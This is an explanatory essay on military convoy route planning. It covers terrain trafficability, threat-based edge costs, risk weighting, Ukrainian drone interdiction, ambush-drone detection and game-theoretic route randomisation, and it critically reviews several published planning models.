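A stochastic map that stores only a percentage for each cell cannot be used to determine which row of the table applies. The remedy is to generate many complete versions of the terrain, each with one rainfall, one set of soil errors and one set of heights, and check whether the entire route is open in each. The share of versions in which it is open is the route's reliability. This takes more storage and computing than multiplying percentages, but it accounts for the correlations and gives the staff the reliability of the whole route, which is what they asked for.

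A driver can steer around a soft patch but not around a missing bridge span. If one of the ten stretches is a bridge and the bridge is gone, the route's chance of being passable falls from 60% to zero, however good the other nine are. The planner will keep showing 60% until somebody reports the loss. If staff put the chance that the bridge has been hit at one in five, the figure should be 48%. Soil and snow data can't provide that estimate, which is why *Multi-Criteria Integer Programming Model for Route Planning in an Off-Road Combat Environment* (Betz, Herber and Niemann, 2026) adds the risk of enemy engagement to soil trafficability.

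The delay from losing a route depends heavily on when the driver learns of the loss. In the earlier example of the truck carrying shells, the best route took 60 minutes and crossed a bridge, and the road through the village took 75. If dispatchers at the depot learn before the truck leaves that the bridge is unusable, the shells arrive 15 minutes late. If the driver finds out at the riverbank, he has already driven for 30 minutes and needs another 30 to return to the depot before starting on the village road, so the shells arrive after 135 minutes, which is 75 minutes late.

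## Putting a price on enemy threat

Ground that can carry a truck may still be in range of an enemy gun. To steer around danger, a route planner must include a number for it in each edge's weight, also called the edge cost. "Edge cost" is clearer here because people also use "weight" for the exchange rate between danger and time.

Earlier work used the same idea. *CHAC. A MOACO Algorithm for Computation of Bi-Criteria Military Unit Path* presented a planner that tracked two quantities separately for each 500-metre cell, the supplies a unit uses in crossing it and the casualties or damage it would suffer there even without combat. In *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014) looked for convoy routes that keep expected casualties low. Their framework needs a good assessment of the potential casualties at every location, and most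 of the difficulty lies in producing that assessment.

### From enemy positions to edge costs

A staff usually starts with reports of where the enemy is and what weapons are there. The simplest method is to draw a circle around each position at the weapon's maximum range and add a penalty to every edge inside it. This overstates the danger behind a hill, so better planners also check the line of sight.

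Suppose an observer's eyes are 112 metres above sea level and the roof of a truck a kilometre away is at 103 metres. The line from eye to roof is at 107.5 metres halfway along, so a bank there hides the truck if it rises to 110 metres but not if it rises only to 105. Software can repeat this check for every cell on the map. If the observer is instead a drone at 400 metres, the line is at about 250 metres halfway along, and neither bank would hide the truck.

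Distance matters inside the circle too. Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, describe a planning framework for unmanned ground vehicles, which have no one aboard. They developed it in Portugal and demonstrated it at an army exercise. ARGUS treats detection as certain close to the enemy and impossible beyond a maximum range R. In between, the chance of detection at distance d is:

P(d) = (1 − ((d − φR) / (R − φR))²)ᵖ

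Here φ is the share of the range within which detection is certain, and p sets how steeply the chance of detection falls with distance. With a range of 2,000 metres, certain detection out to 500 metres and p equal to 1, a vehicle 1,250 metres away has a 75% chance of being seen.

Intelligence staff rarely know exactly where the enemy is. ARGUS therefore accepts a map that gives each cell a probability of containing a particular threat, and averages the chance of detection over all the possible positions. If there is a 60% chance that the observer is at the spot 1,250 metres away, and he is otherwise out of range, the chance of detection falls from 75% to 45%. The average can be low even when one of the possible positions would be disastrous. *Optimized Tactical Route Planning* (Kendall, Koch and Killian, 2023) instead uses robust optimization, a family of methods for finding a plan that still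 works when the uncertain facts turn out badly. Its model moves one unit past one enemy whose location is uncertain.

Several threats may cover the same cell. If a second one has a 20% chance of detecting the vehicle, and the two are independent, the vehicle escapes both with probability 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44, so the combined chance of detection is 56%. *Layered Risk Mapping for Autonomous Patient Transport in Expeditionary Medical Facilities* (2026) uses the same formula, under the name Noisy-OR, to combine terrain, obstacles and other hazards.

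ARGUS then multiplies the chance of detection by a factor for the consequences of being detected. If half of all detections led to the loss of the vehicle, the risk in this cell would be 28%. For a formation, each cell takes the highest risk within the formation's width, so a route doesn't look safe just because its centre line is. Finally, the software converts the risk to −ln(1 − 0.28), or about 0.33. The logarithm serves the same purpose as it did for the chances of getting stuck.

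Reports of past attacks are the other main source for estimating threat. A proposal on an MIT Lincoln Laboratory ideas page describes a tool like Google Maps that would also account for elevation, off-road routes and "significant activities" such as enemy action. It describes operators plotting a route by hand in a commercial map program and then transferring it to the Army's own software. A planner could estimate the risk on a stretch of a route by dividing the number of past attacks there by the number of vehicles that used it, provided someone has counted the vehicles.

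### How many minutes is a hit worth?

Suppose a convoy can take a road or a track. The road takes 40 minutes and has a 4% chance of being hit. The track takes 70 minutes, with a reported chance of 1%. A planner that uses a weighted sum converts danger into minutes and picks the lower total:

total cost = minutes + risk weight × percentage points of risk

| Value of one percentage point | Road | Track | Planner's choice |
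|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 75 | Road |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| 20 minutes | 120 | 90 | Track |

The track takes 30 minutes longer and avoids three percentage points of risk, so the choice flips at 10 minutes per point.

Now suppose the staff have set the value at 20 minutes per point of risk, but the track's true risk is 5%. Its total should have been 170, and the planner has picked the wrong route. No risk weight could justify this choice, since the track is both slower and more dangerous. At that value, the road becomes the better choice once the track's risk exceeds 2.5%, so the staff need to know how confident they are that the risk is below 2.5%.

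The risk weight is a judgement about lives, although it looks like a technical setting. Whoever sets it at 20 minutes per percentage point accepts 2,000 minutes of delay, or about 33 hours, spread over many journeys, to avoid one hit. At the weight where the preferred route changes, the figure is about 17 hours. If a hit kills two people on average, the staff can halve these figures to get the delay they accept to avoid one death.

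Delay can also kill people. A truck carrying blood to a field hospital has more reason to take a fast but exposed road than one carrying spare tyres, and infantry may die if the artillery supporting them runs out of shells. A single risk weight for every convoy is therefore wrong for most of them. The weight should also change when nobody is aboard, because the direct loss is then limited to the robot and its cargo, though the people waiting for the cargo may still suffer.

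The weight given to enemy threat should naturally be set by a commander responsible for both the driver and the unit waiting at the destination. The driver bears the danger of the journey and the unit bears the delay, so each has reason to want a different weight. In practice, the weight may come from a programmer's default or a formula. *Multi-Criteria Multi-Agent Path Planning in Unstructured Off-Road Environments* (2023) used entropy weighting to generate weights for an off-road planner. In its usual form, this method gives more weight to factors that vary more between the options, which is convenient for comparing slopes and vegetation. If a staff added enemy threat, the method would give it little weight wherever all routes were about equally deadly, and a commander might reasonably disagree with that.

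### Weighted sums and hard limits

With a weighted sum, enough saved time can outweigh any amount of danger. A hard limit on total risk prevents this. The staff might ask for the fastest route with no more than a 2% chance of being hit, which gives the track, or no more than 5%, which gives the road. If they ask for 0.5%, there is no route, which can be useful because a person must then decide whether to relax the limit or keep the trucks at the depot.

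A fixed limit can rule out a much faster route over a small difference in estimated risk. A route with a 2.1% risk fails the 2% limit even if it saves an hour, and threat estimates are never accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

Setting a limit can also produce sensible compromises that a weighted sum misses. A third route in the example might take 60 minutes and carry a 2.5% risk. It beats the road only if a percentage point of risk is worth more than 13.3 minutes, and beats the track only if a point is worth less than 6.7 minutes. No value meets both conditions, so minimising a weighted sum will never select this route. But if the shells must arrive within 65 minutes, it is the best of the three. It is also the best if risk is limited to 3%, because the track meets that limit but is slower.

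Some planners ban travel through dangerous map cells, which works badly when every way in is under attack. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, the Ukrainian regional head Vadym Filashkin reported that Russian drones were covering all the roads into Kostyantynivka, Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. A planner that deleted every dangerous road would have found no route into them. *Layered Risk Mapping* avoids this problem for difficult terrain by giving it a high but finite penalty, so the vehicle can still cross it when no lower-risk route exists.

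### Betz and colleagues' integer program

The 2026 model by Betz and colleagues accounts for both soil and enemy threat. The cost of each arc, their term for an edge, depends on the soil's rating cone index and on how close the arc is to known enemy activity and to the routes of earlier convoys. The model presumably includes earlier routes because staying close to them could make convoys predictable. Betz and colleagues evaluate the soil using environmental inputs from external models.

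They express the search as a mixed-integer linear program. Usually, each arc in such a program has a variable that equals 1 if the route uses it and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises the total cost of the arcs used, subject to rules that make them form a continuous path from start to destination. Dijkstra's algorithm would also find a single lowest-cost route, but an integer program lets staff add further rules without inventing a new algorithm. A cap on total risk, for example, would take one more line.

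In their case study, Betz and colleagues simulated tactical conditions in northern Colorado, using fine-resolution environmental data from the area. They varied the risk weights, the vehicle's mobility and the operating conditions to see how the route and its total cost changed. The lowest total cost varied by a factor of about 100,000, depending on the coefficients in the cost function and the properties of the vehicle.

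This does not mean that one journey was 100,000 times more dangerous than another. In the road-and-track example, raising the risk weight from 5 to 20 raises the road's total from 60 to 120, though nothing on the road has changed. A weight of 100,000 would give a total of 400,040. Multiplying every coefficient by the same number would also change the total without changing which route is best.

Because of this spread, the total is useless as a safety score on its own. A headquarters cannot tell its staff to approve any route that scores below 1,000, because 1,000 may be excellent under one set of coefficients and terrible under another. A very large coefficient can also make the other terms irrelevant. If the enemy term is typically thousands of times larger than the soil term, the planner will send a truck through a marsh to get a few metres farther from a reported sniper.

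Betz and colleagues offer the model as a way to quantify such trade-offs, and it seems well suited to that. Staff can rerun the plan with several weights and see whether the route changes. If it follows the same valley under every plausible setting, they don't need to agree on a weight. The Colorado study cannot show which setting would have kept a convoy alive, because the enemy was simulated.

### ARGUS and its three ways of stating a priority

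ARGUS works on a grid of cells about 25 metres across and gives the operator three ways to express what the commander wants. The balanced mode minimises a weighted sum of time and risk. A second mode finds the fastest route on which no cell exceeds a set risk. The third finds the safest route within a time limit.

Soares and Grilo tested the modes on a model of the Santa Margarida military training area, with more than 46,000 nodes covering about 30 square kilometres and a formation 300 metres wide. The threats came from a scenario. The results show how much the stated priority matters:

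| Setting | Distance | Time | Reported chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 4.45 km | 19 min 44 s | 0.00% |
| No cell above 50% risk | 6.62 km | 24 min 3 s | 0.04% |
| Safest within 30 minutes | 6.62 km | 29 min 59 s | 2.29% |
| Safest within 40 minutes | 8.64 km | 39 min 59 s | 12.06% |
| Safest route | 13.17 km | 132 min 41 s | 36.27% |

The second row shows the problem with limiting risk only in single cells. Small risks compound along a route, as they do on soft ground, so ten cells at a permitted 15% each leave only a 20% chance of survival. ARGUS has no mode that caps the risk of the whole journey, though most commanders would probably think they were setting that limit. When Soares and Grilo set a limit of 15% per cell, it ruled out a direct path, and the fallback gave the same route as the safest setting. An operator needs to see when the software has switched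 to a fallback, because the fastest acceptable route and the least bad one call for different decisions.

The slider in the balanced mode is also harder to interpret than it looks. The software puts time and risk on a common scale, and the slider then runs from 0 for the safest route to 1 for the fastest. If the scale for each runs between its values on the fastest and safest routes, time spans 113 minutes and the summed risk cost spans about 226 units, so with the slider in the middle, one minute offsets two units. On the scale that the published survival figures imply, saving ten minutes would then justify a 63% cut in the chance of survival, which few people who chose the middle setting would intend.

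The time limit makes the search harder. When minimizing danger, Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the safest route to each node, but the safest route to a bridge may take so long that the vehicle cannot finish on time, so the planner must also keep a quicker, more dangerous one. Soares and Grilo's APULSE algorithm divides the time allowance into about 8,000 slots and keeps the safest partial route for each cell and slot. It discards any partial route that could not reach the destination in time even at maximum speed.

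The algorithm found the exact optimum in 25 of 26 tests and came within 0.0025% of it in the other. On the largest test it took between 1 and 22 seconds, while the only other algorithm that finished took at least 45. A better search will add little, because the uncertainty in its inputs is far larger than the search's error.

One weakness of ARGUS is that its estimate of a route's risk depends on the cell size, because it treats each cell as a separate chance of being caught. If every cell over the next 100 metres is like the one with a 28% risk, the vehicle's chance of getting through is 27% with four 25-metre cells but 52% with two 50-metre cells, even though the ground and the enemy are the same. The chances are not really independent either, since an observer who misses the truck in one cell may well miss it in the next, for instance because he is asleep.

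The survival percentages are hard to trust for another reason. They match the published equations only if one first divides the route's total risk cost by 20, a step the equations leave out. Without it, the safest route's total of 20.28 would imply a survival chance of about one in 640 million instead of 36%. Dividing every total by the same number does not change which route is safest, but it changes the percentage a commander sees. Soares and Grilo also report two different sets of survival figures for the routes limited to 30 and 40 minutes: 2.29% and 12.06% in one place, and 1.5% and 4.7% in another. The ten extra minutes improve the chance of survival about fivefold in the first set and about threefold in the second.

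Basing risk on the time spent exposed would make it independent of cell size. If a stretch carries a risk cost of 0.01 per minute, five minutes add 0.05 however the software divides the ground. A slow vehicle would also incur more risk than a fast one over the same stretch, which ARGUS's cell costs do not ensure. In a field report from the eastern Donbas, KRDO described a walk planned to take an hour each way that became a five-hour ordeal, with at least 14 attacks by or close encounters with Russian drones. The threat lengthened the journey, which gave the drones more chances to attack.

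Soares and Grilo acknowledge that they assume static terrain and idealised sensors, and they plan to account for objects that block the view. Until they do, their method assigns the same threat penalty to a vehicle behind a ridge as to one in the open at the same distance.

When new threats appear during a mission, ARGUS recalculates only the affected part of the route. In the test with a 30-minute limit, this repair reduced the total risk cost by 30% and raised the reported chance of survival from 1.5% to 5.3%, but it lengthened the journey to 45 minutes. The operator sets how much extra time a repair may take, and for a delivery with a fixed deadline, that setting matters as much as the original limit.

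At ARTEX 25, a Portuguese Army exercise, the team exported a planned route and loaded it into the control software for Vigilant, a remotely operated reconnaissance vehicle. This showed that the two programs could exchange a route. Soares and Grilo do not report that Vigilant drove it, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether the routes the planner rates as safer are safer in practice.

### Threat maps that go out of date

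Russian drone attacks on Ukrainian supply roads show how quickly the inputs can go wrong. They are a form of interdiction, meaning enemy action that blocks a route or attacks those using it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) cites Ukrainian military sources who say strikes on the E-50 highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad began in mid-January 2026. Pavlohrad is about 78 kilometres behind the front. The weapons included the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 kilometres. Russian developers had fitted it with Starlink satellite terminals, which let operators control it at much greater distances.

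SpaceX blocked the Russian terminals on 1 February. By late February the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already reducing long-range attacks on Ukrainian logistics, although Russia still had glide bombs and other drones that did not need Starlink. A route planner that used a 30-kilometre circle for the Molniya would have missed the danger to most of the highway in January, while one that still used the January range a few weeks later would have exaggerated the danger.

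Fibre-optic drones caused a similar problem. The operator controls them through a thin cable, so radio jamming has no effect. In April 2025, NV's *Russian drones use fiber optics for deadly ambush tactics* quoted the Ukrainian member of parliament Roman Kostenko as saying the drones could fly 10 kilometres, land and wait for a truck. Odessa Journal's *Russia has begun using fiber-optic drones against Ukraine* cites the minister Mykhailo Fedorov for a range of up to 50 kilometres, which would put 25 times as much ground within reach.

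Planners can allow for the age of an attack report by letting its effect fade, but the estimated risk should fall towards the average for comparable roads, not towards zero. Suppose an attack raises the estimated risk of a road to 8%, comparable roads average 2%, and the effect of a report halves every 12 hours. If the whole estimate fades towards zero, it will be 1% after 36 hours, and the planner will recommend the recently attacked road over an ordinary one. If only the excess over the average fades, the estimate will be 2.75%, which more plausibly ranks the attacked road as the riskier of the two.

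### Roads that nobody reports from

A road without reported attacks may be safe, or it may have no traffic. Suppose two roads both have a true risk of 5% per trip. Trucks make 200 trips a month on the first and suffer about ten attacks. They make only four trips on the second, with an 81% chance of no attacks. A planner that counts attacks on the incident map will therefore send the next convoy down the second road, even though a trip there is just as risky.

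Dividing attacks by trips gives the busy road the correct risk of 5%, but it gives the quiet road a risk of zero based on only four trips. Even if the quiet road's true risk were 50% per trip, four trucks in a row would get through one time in sixteen.

A better estimate starts from the usual attack rate in the area. With a regional rate of 5%, the staff could add 20 imaginary trips and one imaginary attack to each road's record. The busy road then has 11 attacks in 220 trips, or 5%, and the quiet road has one in 24, or 4.2%. The quiet road's figure depends almost entirely on the regional rate, and the software should show this, because planners might then send a reconnaissance drone before sending a truck.

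Attackers' own videos are another uneven source. The Atlantic Council used strike videos published by Russian war bloggers to show that a disproportionate share of Russian fibre-optic drone attacks between August 2024 and September 2025 took place in the Kursk sector. Such videos are useful for comparing large areas, although the attackers choose which strikes to publish, but they are much weaker evidence about a particular road. The Russian drone unit Rubikon published footage of strikes on the E-50 in January, but from 4 February it stopped giving detailed locations while continuing to post strikes. The Institute for the Study of War takes this as a sign that losing Starlink had hurt the unit's campaign, which is plausible. But even without false reports from the enemy, a map built from Rubikon's posts would have stopped showing strikes on the road, whether the attacks had ended or Rubikon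 had only stopped naming places.

### Attacks that follow the traffic

The risk on a road also depends on how many convoys use it. If a planner moves every convoy from the road to the track, the drone crews have less reason to watch the road. Within days the risk on the track may rise to 5%, but a planner working from last week's reports will still use 1%.

Side tracks are not reliably safe in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian aviation expert who observed Russian forces trying to close certain roads behind the front, particularly dirt roads, by dropping mines from Shahed long-range drones. The model by Betz and colleagues partly accounts for this by including earlier convoy routes in the route cost, but it still treats the enemy as a feature of the map and does not model how an opponent might anticipate the next route.

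Troops who need to cross a bridge may have no alternative route. In December 2025, Russian forces attacked the bridge at Mayaky in Odesa region. Ukrainian and Russian commentators thought Russian forces had probably scattered cluster munitions over it from drones and then fired a ballistic missile at the repair crews. The Ukrainian drone specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov judged that the cluster munitions would not have destroyed the bridge. A mobility map could therefore have correctly kept marking it as passable even though crossing it had become far more dangerous. The planner needs to store the bridge's condition separately from the threat to it, because a bridge under attack may reopen in an hour, unlike a collapsed one.

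### Searching the road for ambush drones

An ambush drone can make a road dangerous even when there is no known enemy position nearby. The operator lands it beside the road, where it waits for a vehicle to approach, much like a mine that can be moved. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian startup is turning to AI* reports that such drones can strike from as little as 30 feet away and that some use solar power while they lie dormant. According to Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road*, they have caught Ukrainian troops in areas where they once felt safe and might not be taking their usual precautions. A threat map based on past attacks would also have shown those areas as safe.

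Ukrainian crews have responded by flying their own drones along the routes where ambushes are most likely. V'yacheslav Shvaydak, the Ukrainian founder of the Danish company Dropla, is trying to automate the search with software called Blue Eyes. According to Business Insider, it processes thermal and ordinary video from cheap quadcopters flying over supply roads. Shvaydak first intended it to find mines just ahead of a convoy, and has since been training it to recognise waiting drones too.

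Dropla Tech's *Dropla Blue Eyes* (2025) describes how the company wants logistics units to use its detection software. A drone sweeps the planned route before the convoy leaves, and the locations of any detections appear on the commander's tablet. A second unit can keep watching from a vehicle during the journey. The software runs on the device without an internet connection. Dropla says this can cut route clearance from several days to one shift, but the pitch gives no figures for how many ambush drones the software finds or misses.

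Digital State UA's *Dropla Tech secures €2.4M to scale battlefield AI*, on a Ukrainian government site, reports that Dropla tested the system through Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, and that it is already active at the front. This is more evidence of actual use than most route software has, but it doesn't establish how much safer a road is after a clean scan, which is what a convoy commander most needs to know.

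Suppose there is a 5% chance that an ambush drone is waiting on a road, and the scanning software detects 80% of such drones. If the software rarely raises false alarms, a clean scan cuts the chance to about 1%. At 20 minutes per percentage point, that 4-point drop is worth 80 minutes of travel time, so good software could change many routes. If the software detects only 40% of the drones, the chance after a clean scan is still about 3%.

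Misses and false alarms have very different consequences. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Dropla mine countermeasures* (2025) describes Dropla's separate system for clearing minefields, where false alarms are acceptable because someone checks them later, but missed mines are not. The first pass marks most of the ground as safe with 80% confidence, which is not enough to declare it safe, and ground robots then raise the confidence to 98%. A convoy with a deadline may have to leave after the first pass, with only 80% confidence.

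A clean scan also goes out of date faster than almost any other input to a route planner. If new ambush drones arrive often enough to add one percentage point of risk per hour, a road that scored 1% at dawn is back at 5% four hours later. A roadside scan doesn't cover drones still in the air. Weather can also prevent the next scan. The Institute for the Study of War reports that cloud and rain limited Ukrainian drone flights during the fighting around Pokrovsk. On such a day, the planner should let the road's estimated risk climb back to 5%, even without new reports.

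## Choosing routes an enemy cannot predict

A planner that always returns its top-ranked route will send convoy after convoy down the same road. A drone crew that has seen a few convoys pass can wait there for the next one, and an enemy with a similar map can predict the route before the first truck leaves by running Dijkstra's algorithm. Switching to the next-best road helps only until the enemy moves there too. RealClearHistory's *Exploring Convoy Attacks, Tactics* (2022) warns convoy commanders that repeating a technique establishes "a pattern of predictability".

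Gen. Reed wants Transcom to randomise its routes for much the same reason. But giving every road an equal chance is a poor plan if one is much longer or more exposed than the others. Planners can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, to calculate how often to use each road.

### A game with two roads

Suppose a truck can take either of two roads. Travel costs 1 on the first and 2 on the second, and an attack adds 4. The enemy can cover only one road and must choose it without knowing which one the truck will take. The truck's total cost is then:

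| | Enemy covers first road | Enemy covers second road |
|---|---|---|
| Truck takes first road | 5 | 1 |
| Truck takes second road | 2 | 6 |

If the truck always takes the first road, the enemy will eventually cover it and the loss will be 5. Always taking the second road is worse, with a loss of 6. If the driver instead tosses a coin before each trip, the average loss is (5 + 2) / 2, or 3.5, when the enemy covers the first road, and (1 + 6) / 2, also 3.5, when the enemy covers the second. Because the average is the same either way, the enemy gains nothing by watching the truck's past trips.

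The coin toss is a mixed strategy, which means choosing a route at random with set probabilities. The enemy also has a best mixed strategy, which is to cover the first road five times in eight. The truck's average loss is then 3.5 on either road. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

Alternating between the roads also uses each one half the time, but an enemy who notices the pattern can cover the truck's road every day. The truck's average cost is then 5.5, which is worse than never varying the route.

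The best probabilities are often unequal. If the second road crosses a bridge and an attack there adds 8 instead of 4, the truck should take the first road two times in three, for an average total of 4. A dispatcher who varies the route by instinct is unlikely to arrive at those odds.

Boidot and colleagues used mixed strategies in their ambush game, in which the enemy can set one ambush. They note that even after many trips, the enemy can at best work out the probability of each route, not which one the next convoy will take.

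A randomly drawn route protects a force only while the draw stays secret. In early 1943 the Japanese navy had to move an invasion force from Rabaul to Lae. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) reports that radio intercepts gave the Americans the origin, destination and date, but not whether the ships would pass north or south of New Britain. The Royal Australian Air Force credits Allied planners with deducing the likely route from codebreaking and other data. Choosing the route by coin toss would have made it harder to deduce, but not if the Japanese had then sent the result in a code the Allies could read.

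If the enemy learns the result of every toss in the two-road game, the average loss rises to 5.5. Tossing a coin is still better than predictably taking the first road every time, as long as the chance of a leak is below 75%.

### From two roads to a road network

Network interdiction is the problem of choosing which links in a network to attack to do the most harm to its traffic. Militaries have studied it as a game for decades. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing* condenses a 1953 study for the US Navy in which one side assigns ships and escorts to routes and the other assigns submarines.

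Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, apply the idea to real road networks. They developed their model with the U.S. Office of Naval Research, mainly for planning the routes of individual vehicles at battalion level and below, and intend it to run on handheld devices. Each edge of the route graph has three numbers:

- a travel cost, in time or distance
- a penalty, which the convoy pays if it crosses the edge while the enemy is attacking it
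- an interdiction cost, which the enemy pays to attack it

The convoy picks a path and the enemy picks a set of edges to attack. Both choose at the same time, and an attacked edge stays dangerous for the whole journey. The convoy tries to minimise, and the enemy to maximise:

total cost = travel costs on the route + penalties for attacked edges on the route

The enemy has a fixed budget, and the interdiction costs of the attacked edges cannot add up to more than that.

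The enemy's best attack plan is hard to compute even when there is only one road and the convoy has no choice. Suppose the enemy has 6 units of resources. Attacking a bridge takes 4 units and adds a penalty of 7, while attacking either of two culverts takes 3 units and adds 5. The bridge gives the most harm per unit, but attacking it leaves too few units to attack a culvert. Attacking both culverts adds 10. This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker packs the most valuable load under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, so the time that known exact methods need can grow extremely fast with the number of items. Because the one-road game is a special case of the full game, finding the full game's equilibrium is also NP-hard.

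Many knapsack problems are still quick to solve in practice. The larger obstacle is the number of possible plans. A city has far too many paths, and too many sets of edges to attack, for a computer to list.

### The double-oracle method

Fortunately, the best mixed strategies often use only a few routes. The double-oracle method tries to find those few without listing the rest. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), for a robot crossing a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. An oracle here is a routine that returns one side's best reply to a fixed strategy on the other side. In the version for convoys, the steps are:

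1. Start with a short list of routes for the convoy and a short list of attack plans for the enemy.
2. Solve the small game in which each side can use only the plans on its list. This gives both sides a mixed strategy.
3. Find the convoy's best reply to the enemy's mixed strategy. Each edge now has a known chance of attack, so the software sets the edge cost to the travel cost plus that chance times the penalty, and runs Dijkstra's algorithm or A*.
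4. Find the enemy's best reply to the convoy's mixed strategy. This is a knapsack problem in which an edge is worth its penalty times the chance that the convoy crosses it.
5. Add both replies to the lists and go back to step 2, until neither side can gain more than a small amount from a new plan.

In the original two-road game, suppose each list starts with only the first road:

| Round | Truck's list | Enemy's list | Truck's best reply | Enemy's best reply | Gap |
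|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First road | Cover first | Second road, cost 2 | Cover first, cost 5 | 3 |
| 2 | Both roads | Cover first | Second road, cost 2 | Cover second, cost 6 | 4 |
| 3 | Both roads | Both | Either road, cost 3.5 | Either road, cost 3.5 | 0 |

The gap is the difference between the costs of the two replies. The cost at the true equilibrium always lies between them, so a staff that stops the software early still knows how far its plan could be from the best one. *The Price of Covertness* (2026) adds routes to its list one at a time and calculates a similar guarantee for a vehicle avoiding sensors.

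The double-oracle method can be much faster than solving the whole game directly. On the biggest problem that McMahan and colleagues solved both ways, it took 18 seconds, while the direct method took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer was running out of memory.

This speed is not guaranteed. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that the method usually needs tens or hundreds of rounds, but they constructed games in which it needs exponentially many. In one of them, each player names a number, the higher number wins, and winning by exactly one counts double. The best reply is therefore never more than one above the highest number already on the lists, so that number can rise by only one each round. Road networks don't seem to cause this problem.

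### Three simulated supply runs

Černý and colleagues tested the method on three journeys, using roads from OpenStreetMap. Two are in Southern California and come from a logistics model that the Office of Naval Research calibrated to resemble Marine Corps training. The third imitates Ukrainian supply runs from Kramatorsk to Niu-York, in the Donetsk region.

They assumed that an attack on a bridge or similar structure destroys the vehicle with probability 0.5, and an attack anywhere else with probability 0.2. The penalties for these attacks were 3 and 1, respectively. If the vehicle meets one attack on a bridge and two elsewhere, its throughput, or probability of getting through, is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%.

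The table shows the results for an enemy budget of 6, the largest they tried. The "safer fixed route" is one chosen to reduce the number of attacks on bridges:

| Journey | Fastest route | Safer fixed route | Mixed strategy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 3.12% | 10% | 70% | 9 seconds |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 1.56% | No improvement | 29% | 84 seconds |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 8% | 20% | 71% | 3 seconds |

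The method needed 99, 140 and 49 rounds. The longest computation was for a network of more than 56,000 nodes. These times are practical for a headquarters, but they were measured on a server processor, so they don't show how long a handheld would take.

The figures for fixed routes assume that the enemy knows the route and uses its whole attack budget on it. On the fastest route from Miramar, that means five attacks on bridges or other elevated stretches, which leaves a convoy about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of getting through. The first convoy down that road would probably do much better, because the enemy would not yet know which road to attack. The 22-fold improvement is therefore measured against a convoy whose route the enemy already knows, and a staff that already varies its routes by hand should expect a smaller gain.

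A mixed strategy is also less useful where the roads converge. The network between Twentynine Palms and the coast is sparse, and with a budget of only 2 the enemy could catch 99% of trips by attacking a bridge. At a budget of 6, the mixed strategy's throughput of 29% is nearly 19 times that of the fastest route, but the convoy still fails to arrive about 70% of the time. A commander who could wait probably should, but the model doesn't include the option of staying at the depot.

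One of the main figures, a 70% throughput for the Miramar journey at a budget of 6, is also uncertain. Černý and colleagues report that 14% of these trips meet no attack and 86% meet one attack on a bridge, which implies a throughput of 57%. That would still be about 18 times the fastest route's throughput.

A more serious concern is that the model makes some stretches near the start and the destination immune from attack. The published formula sets interdiction costs highest there, and the most expensive edges always cost more than the enemy's entire budget. This may be reasonable for a well-guarded depot, but it seems backwards for a supply run towards the front, where the last few kilometres are usually the easiest for enemy drones and guns to reach. The results depend heavily on this assumption, because all routes to a destination must eventually meet. If the enemy could easily attack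 the stretch where they meet, choosing among the routes at random would achieve very little.

### Getting the enemy's strength wrong

The software needs the enemy's budget as an input, but no staff will know it exactly. If the plan for the Kramatorsk journey is made for a budget of 1 and the true budget is 6, throughput falls from 71% to 42%. For Miramar, it falls from 70% to 38%. On the sparse Twentynine Palms network, the worst plan against a budget of 6 is the one made for a budget of 3, which achieves 16% throughput instead of 29%.

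Planning for a strong enemy can give worse results if the enemy turns out to be weaker. Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Contested Logistics*, found only a small loss in a wider model that also covers cargo, warehouses and several kinds of transport, but the newer results show a larger one. On the Miramar journey, a plan made for a budget of 6 achieves only 57% against a true budget of 3, while the plan made for 3 achieves 85%. A staff would do better to test several plans against several budgets and choose one that never does very badly.

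Some plans made for the wrong budget achieve higher throughput than the plan made for the true one. On the Kramatorsk journey, when the true budget is 6, the plan made for a budget of 5 achieves 80%, while the plan made for 6 achieves 71%. This can happen because the method minimises the average penalty and travel cost rather than maximising throughput.

Suppose every convoy under one plan meets one attack on a bridge. The average penalty is 3 and throughput is 50%. Under a second plan, half the convoys meet no attack and the other half meet three attacks on bridges. The average penalty rises to 4.5, but throughput also rises, to 56%, because a third attack does little further harm to a convoy that the first two have probably destroyed. A planner that minimises the average penalty will choose the first plan, although fewer convoys arrive.

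Logarithmic edge costs work against defenders in fixed positions, which is how Samanta and Reddy (2025) use them in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Evader Pathfinding in Static Pursuit Scenarios*. They are unsuitable when the enemy randomises, because averaging the logarithms gives the geometric mean of the survival probabilities, which can rank plans differently from throughput. The geometric mean is 35% for the second plan and 50% for the first.

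*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) presents a sensible workaround, an algorithm that uses logarithmic costs only to propose routes and then scores each proposal by the exact average. Military route software could do the same, and it should at least show the throughput next to the penalty.

An enemy can also exploit errors in the estimated travel costs. Suppose a learned model estimates the costs of two roads as 1 and 10, when they are really 1 and 2. It picks the right road every time, so it looks perfect in training. Then the enemy openly blocks the first road, which adds 4 to its cost. The second road is now better, at 2 against 5, but the model still estimates it at 10 and sends the truck into the blockage.

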